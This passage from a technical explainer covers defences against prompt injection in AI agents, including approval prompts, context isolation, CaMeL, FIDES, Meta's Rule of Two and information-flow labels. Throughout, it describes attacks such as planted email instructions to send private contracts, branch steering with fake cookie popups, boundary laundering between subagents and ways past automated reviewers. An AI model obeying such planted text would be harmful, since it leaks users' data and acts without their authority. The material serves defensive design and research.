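A session can last longer than users expect. Closing the window doesn't withdraw an approval given for the session, and the approval can still apply when the user resumes the session later. An approval saved with Always Allow remains in effect after a restart. In harnesses that have response approval, saved permission to fetch from a site doesn't turn it off, so users who save that permission because they are tired of request prompts don't accidentally give up reviewing responses.

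Lasting consent weakens each of the three approvals differently. Request approval is meant to make someone look at the address, but nobody does once the whole host has permission. If the attacker runs the host, or can see what it receives, later requests can carry private data there without prompting the user. Lasting response approval covers text that nobody has written yet, so a page that was harmless when the user approved it may contain an injection next week. For actions, a user might allow a build command for the session while the context is clean, and the permission would still hold after the agent reads a hostile bug report. A client could suspend saved approvals once the context is tainted.

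An exploit of GitHub's MCP server used a public issue to leak private code. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the leak by checking each action. The researchers at security company Invariant Labs who found the problem suspected that many users choose "always allow" instead.

Permissions also tend to accumulate. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) studied 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found only two that had any way to narrow permissions users had widened. The code editor Cursor does this through an administrator policy, and the agent platform OpenClaw has a feature for it. VS Code, though, has a command that clears all saved approvals and another for changing them one at a time. Users have to remember to run these commands, whereas a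 time limit would take effect without them.

Users can also consent to everything at once. In spring 2026, GitHub (2026) announced a choice of permission levels for each VS Code session, including one that bypasses approvals. Under the current version of that level, Allow all, the agent runs every tool call without confirmation. The user approves every action before the agent has read anything, when they know least about what might steer it.

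Even at the manual level, the client doesn't necessarily ask about everything. In a Copilot session, the software can approve read-only or sandboxed commands (those run with restricted access to files and the network) before it checks the user's own rules, so a rule that requires confirmation may have no effect on them. If an organisation forbids automatic approval of a tool, a person still may not confirm each call. Anyone who relies on confirmation prompts for security has to check which calls produce one.

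### How often to ask

Asking the user at every step can take longer than doing the task by hand, even when each prompt is useful. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) looked for the schedule of checks that takes the least time. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip and editing an image. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Six said they were still unsure when to look, even though they could take control at any moment.

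The participants usually dealt with errors in the same way. They confirmed whether the result was right and, if it wasn't, went back through the steps to find the first mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the rest. Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model of the expected time from one verified step to the end of the task:

The expected time is the sum of three terms. The first is the time to confirm the next checkpoint. The second is the chance of no error by then, multiplied by the expected time for the remaining steps. The third is a sum over each step where the first error could be, of the chance that it is there multiplied by the time to diagnose, correct, redo and finish from that point.

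The chance that the first error occurs at a given step is the chance that every earlier step since the last check succeeded, multiplied by the chance that this step fails. In the model, every step after an error is also wrong. An algorithm works backwards from the last step, which is always checked, and finds for each position the next checkpoint that gives the lowest expected time.

The best schedule depends mainly on how reliable the agent is. Suppose two steps remain and each confirmation, inspection and repeated step takes one second. We can leave out the time to type a correction, since the user has to fix an error whenever the check happens. If each step succeeds 85% of the time, the formula gives an average of 2.4 seconds for a single check at the end and 3.1 seconds for a check after each step. If each step succeeds only half the time, checking after each step is slightly faster,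 at 8.0 seconds against 8.5. In a five-step example in the paper, the best schedule also uses a single check for the last two steps, which are each 85% reliable.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the approach with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in a shopping task, an image-editing task and a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's schedule and a single check at the end. The model's schedule reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. The study didn't test confirming every step, so it doesn't show how much time the schedule saves over doing that. In the benchmarks the paper cites, agents often completed only 30% to 60% of tasks. As agents become more reliable, the model's schedule will include fewer checks.

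That would be a poor reason to ask the user less often about untrusted content. The model assumes that errors occur at random, at rates a developer can estimate from past runs, but an attacker chooses when to strike and may wait for the gap between two checks. The model also places each check after the agent has acted and assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step. This works for a wrong item in a shopping cart, but not for contracts sent to a stranger, which can't be recalled.

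A schedule like this also assumes that everything before a successful check is correct. That assumption can fail after an agent reads a hostile page, because the files may look as they should while a planted instruction in the agent's context could still affect a later step. The schedule could sensibly set how often a user reviews the agent's progress, with separate approval for steps the agent can't undo.

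### What deployed agents ask for

Most agent products already ask for some kind of consent while the agent is running. Wang and colleagues sorted the security features of the 21 systems they studied into five categories, using documentation and other material published up to April 2026. They counted a system in a category if it had at least one feature of that kind.

| Category | Systems out of 21 |
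|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent can reach | 16 |
| Approval of individual operations at runtime | 15 |
| Written rules for the agent | 14 |
| Labels for trust in data or tools | 0 |
| Automated checks of actions against the user's request | 0 |

Wang and colleagues see the popularity of runtime approval as evidence that companies have found human judgement more reliable than automated checks. But companies may have adopted prompts because they are easy to add and leave the decision to the user. The count shows how common prompts are, but finding out how many attacks they stop would require a separate test. The count also puts every kind of runtime approval in one category, so readers can't tell how many of the 15 systems ask users to approve responses as well as actions.

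VS Code's response approval is consistent with the count of zero for trust labels. Wang and colleagues define a trust label as a mark that the system carries through the agent's work and uses to control later decisions. When a VS Code user approves a page, its text enters the context without a label that later tool calls have to respect. A saved rule that accepts all responses from one domain is closer to a trust label, since it records the user's trust in a source, but it only skips the review of that domain's pages. Both features therefore belong under runtime approval. The survey's references include GitHub's command-line agent but not VS Code, so the count may not have covered the editor's features.

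The survey's count of zero soon went out of date. A month after the survey's cutoff, Microsoft announced trust labels for its Agent Framework, which the survey covers. These labels fit the definition because the software can use them to decide whether a later call may run. The WebMCP hints that Chrome for Developers recommends fit it less well, because each client decides whether to carry them forward to the next tool call.

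## Keeping untrusted content away from the model that chooses actions

An approval prompt protects users only if they notice what is wrong. A client can depend less on users' attention by using context isolation, which keeps untrusted content out of the context of the model that chooses the tool calls. If that model never reads a stranger's email, an instruction in the email can't change which tools the model calls.

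Isolation often uses two models. The planner model chooses the tool calls, and the quarantined model reads untrusted content but cannot call tools. Both can be copies of the same model, because the separation comes from what each one receives and what the client lets it do.

A sandbox restricts what an agent's actions can reach, but the agent still reads the hostile text, which can steer it toward anything the sandbox permits. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that queries a company's databases and analyses the results with Python code. Sandboxing the code can protect other systems, but the agent can still leak data through its analysis and charts. They recommend sandboxing for every agent and treat isolation as a separate design choice.

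### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for building agents that resist prompt injection. Each pattern limits what planted text can do, but also prevents the agent from doing some tasks.

| Pattern | What the planner model never sees | What an injection can still change | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Any tool output | Only the text that the tool shows the user | Use one result to choose the next step |
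| Plan-then-execute | Untrusted text before it has fixed its list of calls | The contents of those calls | Add a call after seeing a result |
| Map-reduce | The documents themselves | The result for its own document | Answer questions that require reading several documents together |
| Dual LLM | The values of variables that hold untrusted text | Those values | Choose an action by reading the content |
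| Code-then-execute | Any tool output before it has written the whole program | Values, and the choice between branches already in the program | Handle a situation the program doesn't cover |
| Context-minimisation | The user's original wording, when it writes the reply | The query the model made from that wording | Use details in the reply that the query left out |

In an action-selector design, the model matches each request to an action in a fixed list and never sees the result. In a customer service chatbot, for example, one action might be fetching a link to the customer's last order. Developers have to write every action in advance. For an assistant that finds and sorts a user's files, this design loses most of the benefit of having a language model do the searching.

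Plan-then-execute is more flexible because the model can read results while it carries out its plan. It suits the earlier task of sending a schedule to the boss. With more powerful tools, a fixed list of calls is weak protection. For example, if a file assistant's plan contains only commands for finding and moving files, an injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

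Map-reduce gives each document to a separate model that has no harmful tools and can return only a restricted answer. Suppose the user wants all of this month's invoices sent to the accounts department. For each file, a model answers yes or no to whether it is an invoice, and the agent emails the files marked yes. Malicious instructions in a file can cause that file to be sent, as a fake invoice could, but they can't make the agent open or send anything else.

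Context-minimisation deals with hostile text in the user's prompt. The user may have copied the text from an attacker's website, or may be the attacker, as when a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, the client software deletes the customer's message, and the model writes its reply from the query and its results. Deleting the message doesn't remove hostile text from the results, so an agent that reads web pages or emails needs another pattern as well.

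Four of the paper's ten case studies also consider asking the user for confirmation, and each one reveals a different weakness:

- The file assistant would ask before each command, but many users can't judge commands.
- The database agent would ask about each transfer of data, so the number of prompts would grow with every question and every repeated query.
- The email assistant would ask before each consequential action, but a reply could carry private data in characters that don't appear on the screen.
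- The coding agent would ask before downloading a package. An attacker could instead have it add a line of code that needs a malicious package, and wait for the developer to install the package when the program fails.

### Task A with two models

Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. The planner model works with variables that stand for untrusted text, and the client, which is ordinary software, substitutes the real text only when a tool or the quarantined model needs it. For Task A, "save a summary of this email", the steps could be:

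1. The client gives the planner model the user's request and the tool descriptions, but not the email.
2. The planner asks the client to open the selected email and store the text as `$EMAIL`.
3. The client does so and tells the planner only that `$EMAIL` now exists.
4. The planner asks for a summary of `$EMAIL`, to be stored as `$SUMMARY`.
5. The client starts the quarantined model with a fresh context that contains the email and the instruction to summarise it. It stores the output without showing it to the planner.
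6. The planner calls the tool that saves files, with a file name it has chosen and `$SUMMARY` as the contents.
7. The client replaces `$SUMMARY` with the real text and writes the file.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's contracts, the quarantined model may try to follow it. But it has no tool for opening or sending anything, so it can only write text into `$SUMMARY`. The planner carries on with its task because it never reads that text.

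Isolation doesn't protect the summary itself, which may still be false or repeat the planted instruction. The planner can't detect either problem because it has no access to the summary. The isolation lasts beyond the session only if the client keeps the untrusted label on the saved file.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) follows the code-then-execute pattern. Its planner writes a complete Python program from the user's request before any tool runs (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). FIDES, a related system, hides tool outputs from its planner, which chooses one call at a time.

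Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a private contract and send the summary to the address given in an email. A simplified program could be:

```python
email = read_email("selected")
address = quarantined_model("Find the address for replies", email)
contract = read_file("contract.pdf")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this contract", contract)
send_email(address, summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program line by line and attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities. The summary inherits the contract's record, and the address inherits the email's. The email can't affect the summary, because the quarantined model processes the contract in a separate call.

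Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks both arguments against a security policy, which might forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read it. If the email causes the quarantined model to return an attacker's address, this check stops the message. It would also stop a genuine request if the rightful recipient were missing from the contract's list of readers.

The program provides control-flow integrity: untrusted content can't add a tool call the planner didn't write. The policy protects the data inside the calls. Researchers often test CaMeL with its policies off, as Peters-Gill and colleagues did, and those tests measure only the effect of the fixed program.

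The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel applications. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's record on it as a near-zero rate of successful attacks with high utility, meaning that the agent still completes most tasks. A later test in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the security but found much lower utility. It ran CaMeL with its designers' code and policies on 57 of the tasks, leaving out the office applications. It used a fixed attack and an adaptive one, in which a model repeatedly rewrote the planted text according to how often it had succeeded. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did better.

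| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 22.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

The completion rates come from runs without an attack. Rates measured during attacks can be misleading because some AgentDojo injections overwrite the information the task needs. In an example from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted text replaces the bill's details, so the agent can't complete the task.

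CaMeL reduced these models' utility by between 25 and 51 percentage points. Most of them are small and inexpensive, and stronger models seem to lose less. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which a main agent delegates work to four others. Running CaMeL in every agent reduced task success by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

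Better models won't necessarily remove the remaining drawbacks. Most of the failures Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because the planner had committed to a program before seeing any data. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The main agent's program then used the wrong data, whereas a planner that could read the reply might have detected the mismatch. The planner also needs each tool's output format in advance, so the researchers had to add these formats to the tool descriptions.

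Later work also found flaws in the interpreter. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss two that Garby, Gordon and Sands reported in 2026. The first is that the interpreter can mark a value as trusted even though it depends indirectly on untrusted content. For example, a program might set `approved` to false and change it to true only if an email contains the word "yes". If the word is missing, the interpreter skips that line and can leave `approved` marked as trusted, although the email determined its value. The second is that CaMeL retries failed runs. Some failures depend on the security policy, so a series of retries can leak information. Neither flaw lets an email add a call to the program.

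### Why Task B breaks isolation

If a user asks an agent to "do the ten things listed in this email", a planner that can't read the email can write the line of code that opens it, but not the ten calls that should follow. Ma and colleagues call such requests action-open. In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

An undefended agent is also most vulnerable on these tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attack succeeded in 87.5% of action-open cases, compared with 43.3% of cases where the request specified the action and all its details. The 87.5% figure comes from only 24 cases, but Ma and colleagues found the same order with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

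Li and colleagues count only 6 tasks out of 97 in AgentDojo that require the agent to change its plan along the way, so a defence that always follows its first plan can score well. They built AgentDyn, a benchmark whose 60 tasks all require replanning. Each task also includes at least one helpful instruction in outside content. For example, a checkout page might ask the shopper to log in first, and an agent that ignores the instruction can't finish the purchase.

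According to Ma and colleagues, CaMeL scored zero on every AgentDyn measure. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL also completed no tasks with any of the models. The absence of successful attacks means little here, because an agent that gets nothing done is easy to secure. The result may also exaggerate how much isolation itself limits an agent's ability to complete tasks. CaMeL needs detailed policies for each set of applications, which is why Ma and colleagues chose not to run it on AgentDyn themselves, and some of the failures may come from missing or unsuitable policies.

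*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) holds that if a user explicitly delegates trust to outside content, as in "follow this recipe", the resulting actions are authorised within the scope of the delegation. For Task B, this leaves open how much of what the email asks for the user has authorised. The nine room bookings are presumably within the scope, but the user's request doesn't settle whether sending the contracts is.

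### Passing a little of the content through

Developers can try to make tasks like Task B work by giving the planner, or its program, a restricted version of the content. The tightest restriction is to allow only a fixed set of outputs. The planner could write a loop in which the quarantined model labels each item in the email as "room booking" or "other". For a booking, the quarantined model would also pick a room from a list and a time. The agent would then make the nine bookings and leave the contracts to the user.

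This stops the transfer because the program has no branch that sends a folder. An attacker could still make the agent book the wrong room, or a hundred rooms if the program sets no limit. The planner must also have known to expect room bookings. To handle emails about anything else, the planner has to write more branches, and each one gives an attacker another action to choose from. Ten yes-or-no checks can produce 1,024 combinations of answers, and the planner is unlikely to have considered them all.

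*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) tested this approach on agents that look at a screen, click and type. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a plan with many fallbacks. At each branch, quarantined models look at the screen and answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks.

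The fixed plan prevented planted instructions from adding new actions, but Foerster and colleagues found an attack, which they call branch steering, that uses actions already in the plan. They put a fake cookie popup inside an advertisement. When the plan required the location of a cookie popup to click, the quarantined model returned the location of the advertisement, and the click took the agent to a site the attacker controlled.

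Policies are little help here because the same click can close a banner or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that point on the screen. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check the first. Both checks are only probabilistic, and the researchers designed attacks that exploit the limits of each.

A follow-up system called COBRA checks the web requests and MCP calls that result from the agent's actions, and can use an approved map of a site to tell the site's operations apart. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) lists two problems that COBRA leaves open: how a planner without access to the screen should recover from an unexpected state, and how to check the meaning of free text inside an otherwise valid request. Even a booking form with a comments field raises the second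 problem.

A structured summary lets more of the content through. The quarantined model fills in a form, and the planner reads the form instead of the email. The protection depends on what the fields allow. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a medical chatbot that records symptoms in a rigid format with no open-ended answers, so the form can't carry an injection. In their coding example, the quarantined model turns documentation into a list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. They think an instruction is unlikely to survive the conversion, but they don't rule it out.

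A single free-text field, such as "notes", or a summary in ordinary prose removes most of the protection, because the quarantined model can copy a planted instruction into it. Even a strict form can contain false values, such as ten years of experience that a job applicant doesn't have. For Task B, the form would have to be general enough to describe any action the email might request, so it would allow the transfer of the contracts as well as the bookings.

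### Subagents

A subagent is an agent that another agent calls as if it were a tool. It has its own context, so the web pages and files it reads don't enter the main agent's context directly. This resembles quarantine, but a subagent usually has tools of its own, and the main agent usually reads its report as ordinary text. Malicious instructions in a web page can hijack the subagent or reach the main agent through the report.

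Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that untrusted content can spread even when every agent runs CaMeL. In their demonstration, a main agent could call a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of all job applicants' details on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

The database agent and the main agent both followed their programs, because their planners never saw the planted text. The main agent's program then inserted the summary into a message asking the notification agent to send the summary to Julie. The notification agent treated that message as its user's request, so its planner read the planted instruction as part of the request. It wrote a program that sent the Slack message and also emailed the data to the attacker.

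Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term "boundary laundering" for content losing its untrusted status when it passes from one agent to another. They also prove that if agents can pass tool results to one another and at least one tool returns untrusted content, some user request will let that content determine another agent's plan.

Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and variables, which the planner can use without reading. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The variables keep their records of origin as they move between agents.

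On a version of AgentDojo that divides each set of tools among several agents, attacks with GPT-4.1 succeeded in 36.1% of cases without CaMeL, 0.5% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents did so through boundary laundering. This was rare, but the benchmark's attacks weren't adapted to exploit boundary laundering, so an attacker who targets it might succeed more often. On AssetOpsBench, adding multi-CaMeL lowered utility by a further 3.2 points on average.

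Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a looser arrangement in its auto mode, in which an automated reviewer approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer checks a subagent's work at the start and end. The first check happens when the main agent delegates a task, and the reviewer can refuse the delegation. This is the best time to notice that the user never asked for the task, because once the subagent has received it, the main agent's instruction looks like a user's request.

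When the subagent finishes, the reviewer examines everything it did, in case something it read has hijacked it. If the reviewer finds a problem, the client adds a security warning before the results but still passes them to the main agent. This preserves useful work when the alarm is false, but the main agent then reads text that may be hostile, with only a warning to protect it. A subagent that took no suspicious action but repeated a planted instruction in its report could pass the return check. Anthropic also scans the text that agents read for signs of injection, which might catch the instruction earlier but has the usual weaknesses of a filter.

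A client could apply the same idea to web pages by having a model without tools read each page in a separate context and return only an answer to the agent's question. That model can't take harmful actions itself, and much of the page never reaches the agent. But a free-text answer can carry a planted instruction, so the client still has to treat the agent's context as tainted.

### Harm without an extra tool call

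Isolation protects the choice of actions, but planted text can still corrupt the answers, rankings or reviews that users often want, even when the agent makes the correct tool calls. Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers. A paper might contain the claim that it is widely regarded as the best work in its field, which isn't an instruction but could still raise its score.

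They define a property, judgment integrity, that rules this out. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted data, and J(q, d) the agent's decision. Let δ be an addition to the data that wouldn't change the correct answer, such as the paper's praise of itself. Judgment integrity requires that, for every such addition,

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

where d ⊕ δ is the data with the addition. Qu and colleagues credit CaMeL with fully protecting the choice of tool calls and the flow of data, which is generous given the flaws in its interpreter. They conclude that it does nothing to ensure judgment integrity, because its guarantees cover tool calls and not the quality of the model's reasoning.

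The results from Ma and colleagues may include some harm of this kind. Every successful attack on CaMeL involved a travel task. Many of those tasks ask for a hotel or restaurant recommendation, which planted text could change without an extra tool call.

Some forms of isolation do limit this harm. In the résumé-screening example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a separate model scores each résumé on its own against fixed criteria, and the agent then ranks the scores. An applicant can still inflate their own score, as they could by lying in an ordinary résumé, so individual scores aren't reliable. But they can't make the agent reject other applicants who worked for a certain company, which they could do if one model read all the résumés together.

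Judgment integrity also wouldn't stop every deception. It covers additions that a careful reader would ignore, but a false claim about battery life in a product listing is relevant to the decision. An agent could satisfy the definition and still recommend the wrong product because it believed the listing.

Corrupted text can also harm people other than the user. In the email assistant example, a quarantined model drafts a reply that the planner never reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the draft to send instructions to the user's coworkers, or new prompt injections to the coworkers' agents. If the quarantined model has also received private emails, the draft could contain hidden data from them. The planner's plan includes sending a reply, so control-flow integrity doesn't prevent these attacks.

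One possible safeguard is to make the agent cite the passages behind its conclusions, so that the user can check them. A shopping agent, for example, would quote a review for each advantage and disadvantage it lists. The user could then see why the agent recommended a product, but not whether a planted review had caused it to leave out a better one.

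## Rules that decide when to ask, block or proceed

Even with isolation, the client must decide whether to run a tool call, block it or ask the user when the planner has read the email in Task B or is about to send private data out. It could follow any of four rules, which differ in how many prompts the user sees and which harmful calls get through.

### Prompts on Tasks A and B

The simplest rule is to ask before every consequential action. Under this rule, the user sees one prompt in Task A, where the only such action is saving the summary, and ten prompts in Task B.

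A client that tracks untrusted content can wait to ask the user until the context is tainted. This doesn't reduce the number of prompts on either task, because both start with the email, but it helps when the agent works from trusted data. If the user lists ten bookings in the request, a client that asks about every action shows ten prompts, while one that asks only in a tainted context shows none.

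The other two rules are Meta's Rule of Two, which limits what an agent can do in one session, and information-flow control, which tracks labels through the agent's work and checks them before each call.

| Rule | Prompts in Task A | Prompts in Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every consequential action | 1 | 10 |
| Ask only in a tainted context | 1 | 10 |
| Rule of Two | 0 or 1 | At least 1 |
| Information-flow control with hidden content | 0 | 10, or 1 with endorsement |

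### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes its name from a rule for programmers who work on the Chrome browser. According to Chromium's *Security* guidance, code should never combine more than two of three risks: an unsafe programming language, untrustworthy inputs and the lack of a sandbox. Meta's version applies until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

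- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three is not allowed to work autonomously unless it starts a new session with a fresh context window. Otherwise, Meta requires at least supervision, "via human-in-the-loop approval or another reliable means of validation". The rule doesn't specify how many approvals are needed or what the user should see, so the table gives only a minimum for Task B. "Another reliable means" could include an automated reviewer, and Meta plans research in that direction.

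Restricting one of the properties, without removing it entirely, can be enough to satisfy the rule. Meta's example is an email assistant with access to a private inbox containing strangers' messages. It complies if it can send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. By the same reasoning, a client could do Task A without asking the user for approval if the only change the agent could make were to create one new file in a fixed folder. With ordinary write access to the user's files, the agent would have all three properties and need approval.

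A fresh session helps only if nothing untrusted enters it. For Task B, if one session turned the email into a list of ten actions and a second carried them out, the attacker's item would still be on the list. The user would have to review the list before the second session acted on it, which amounts to endorsement.

Meta also allows an agent to switch properties during a session. For example, an agent might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Because the web text is still in its context, the agent would have all three properties by Meta's definition if it could overwrite internal files, so the client would have to disable those writes too.

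In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because it covers changes of state, which his lethal trifecta leaves out. But he objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, such as files in a sandbox. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it means developers have to judge correctly which systems are sensitive.

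The rule is easy to apply because it depends on what an agent could do, which a developer knows before the session starts. This also makes the rule coarse, since an agent connected to an inbox has property A even in a session where it opens only the user's own notes.

### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control depends on what the agent has read. Dorothy Denning described its mathematical basis in 1976. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to AI agents and presents FIDES, a planner built on it.

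Each piece of data has an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The integrity label is T for trusted or U for untrusted. The confidentiality label can be as simple as public or secret, but a more precise version lists the people who may read the data.

When an agent derives something from two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that respects both originals. For integrity, T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted. For reader sets, the join is the intersection, because only someone who may read both sources should read a text based on both:

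{Ana, Ben, Cleo} ⊔ {Ben, Cleo, Dev} = {Ben, Cleo}

The labels move through the agent loop as follows:

1. A tool returns data with a label, which can cover the whole result or a single field.
2. If the client adds the data to the context, the context's new label is the join of its old label and the data's label.
3. The model proposes a tool call. The call and any arguments the model writes get the context's label, because no one can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced them.
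4. The client checks these labels against a policy before it runs the call.
5. The tool's output gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and the data the tool read.

Suppose Ben asks his agent to write an update based on a contract and a budget, look up a delivery date on a public web page, and email the update to Cleo.

| The agent reads | Label on that data | Label on the context afterwards |
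|---|---|---|
| Ben's request | Trusted; anyone | Trusted; anyone |
| The contract | Trusted; Ana, Ben, Cleo | Trusted; Ana, Ben, Cleo |
| The budget | Trusted; Ben, Cleo, Dev | Trusted; Ben, Cleo |
| The web page | Untrusted; anyone | Untrusted; Ben, Cleo |

The contract and budget narrow the set of readers without affecting trust. The web page does the opposite.

### Trusted action and permitted flow

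Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies for tool calls. Under the first, trusted action, a consequential call may run only if the agent chose it in a trusted context. In its strict form, every argument has to be trusted as well:

integrity(ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ) = T

Here ℓ_f is the label on the decision to call tool f, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels on its arguments. Kolluri and colleagues use a looser form that requires trust only in the decision and in sensitive arguments, such as a recipient. Task A needs the looser form because the summary is untrusted text from the quarantined model, and the strict form would stop the agent from saving it. The looser form lets the client save the summary without asking the user, because the planner chose the action and the file name before reading anything untrusted.

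Under the second policy, permitted flow, a call may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. If R is the set of recipients and S the set of permitted readers, the condition is R ⊆ S.

In Ben's session, the web page might contain an instruction to email the budget to an attacker. Permitted flow stops this message because the attacker is not in {Ben, Cleo}. But the page might instead contain an instruction to tell Cleo that Ben has accepted a higher price. Cleo may read everything in the context, so this message passes, even though it is false and a stranger prompted it. Permitted flow limits where data can go, but a planted instruction can still change what the agent tells people who are allowed to receive that data.

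The two policies can also be combined. The table compares the results for three messages. Ben himself asks for the third before the agent opens the web page.

| Message | Trusted action | Permitted flow | Either one is enough | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget to an attacker, context tainted | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| False claim to Cleo, context tainted | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed | Stopped |
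| Contract and budget to Dev, at Ben's request | Allowed | Stopped | Allowed | Stopped |

The trusted action rule permits the third message because a disclosure from a trusted context is presumably deliberate. Kolluri and colleagues use the "either" version for tools that send data and the trusted action rule for other consequential tools. The "either" version reduces the number of prompts the user sees, but it lets the false claim reach Cleo without one.

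The choice of policy also affects what researchers count as an attack. With FIDES's policies on, AgentDojo still recorded three successful attacks, all on Slack tasks. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases by hand and decided that none was a real success, partly because the policy allowed certain actions in an untrusted context, such as sending a Slack message that contained no link and broke no confidentiality rule. Their criterion is a fair test of whether the software enforced its policy, but someone who received a misleading message might still call it an attack.

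Labels on data also don't track what the agent's choices reveal. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may learn something about the private data that guided those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation because preventing such leaks would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private.

### When the planner looks at hidden content

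FIDES hides a tool result in a variable only if adding it would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner can therefore receive a list of bank transactions with the dates and amounts visible but the descriptions hidden, since a stranger could have written them. The planner can pass the variables to tools or have a quarantined model process them, as in the dual LLM pattern.

The planner can also inspect a variable, which puts the text in its context and taints the context. This lets FIDES attempt tasks that CaMeL's fixed program can't. In Task B, the planner would inspect the email and propose the first booking, which would fail the trusted-action policy. FIDES blocks the call and reports the block to the planner, which can look for another way to finish. A client with a user available could ask for approval instead, but it would have to ask ten times.

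A less drastic option is to inspect only a restricted answer. FIDES can add a data type to each label and rank the types by how much information they carry. A yes-or-no answer carries less than a choice from a fixed list, which carries less than free text. A policy could then let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email influence a consequential action but bar free text from doing so.

For example, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planner reads that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. An attacker could still make the agent create a false event, but not take a different kind of action. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of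 their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks don't need them.

Hiding content from the planner does not guarantee protection by itself, because the planner may still read it. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent built on GPT-4o and 21 against FIDES. These counts exclude cases that AgentDojo had misjudged. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent, but the agents differed in how many ordinary tasks they could still complete, shown here as percentages for runs without attacks.

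| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Travel is the exception because many of its tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks. The basic agent loses nothing there, while FIDES has to use variables without any benefit. A stronger model handles variables better, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

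Many of the remaining failures are by design. Costa and colleagues classify about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks as data-dependent, meaning that the correct tool calls depend on what the tools return. Some banking tasks resemble Task B because they ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks the payment in these tasks because the file has tainted the context.

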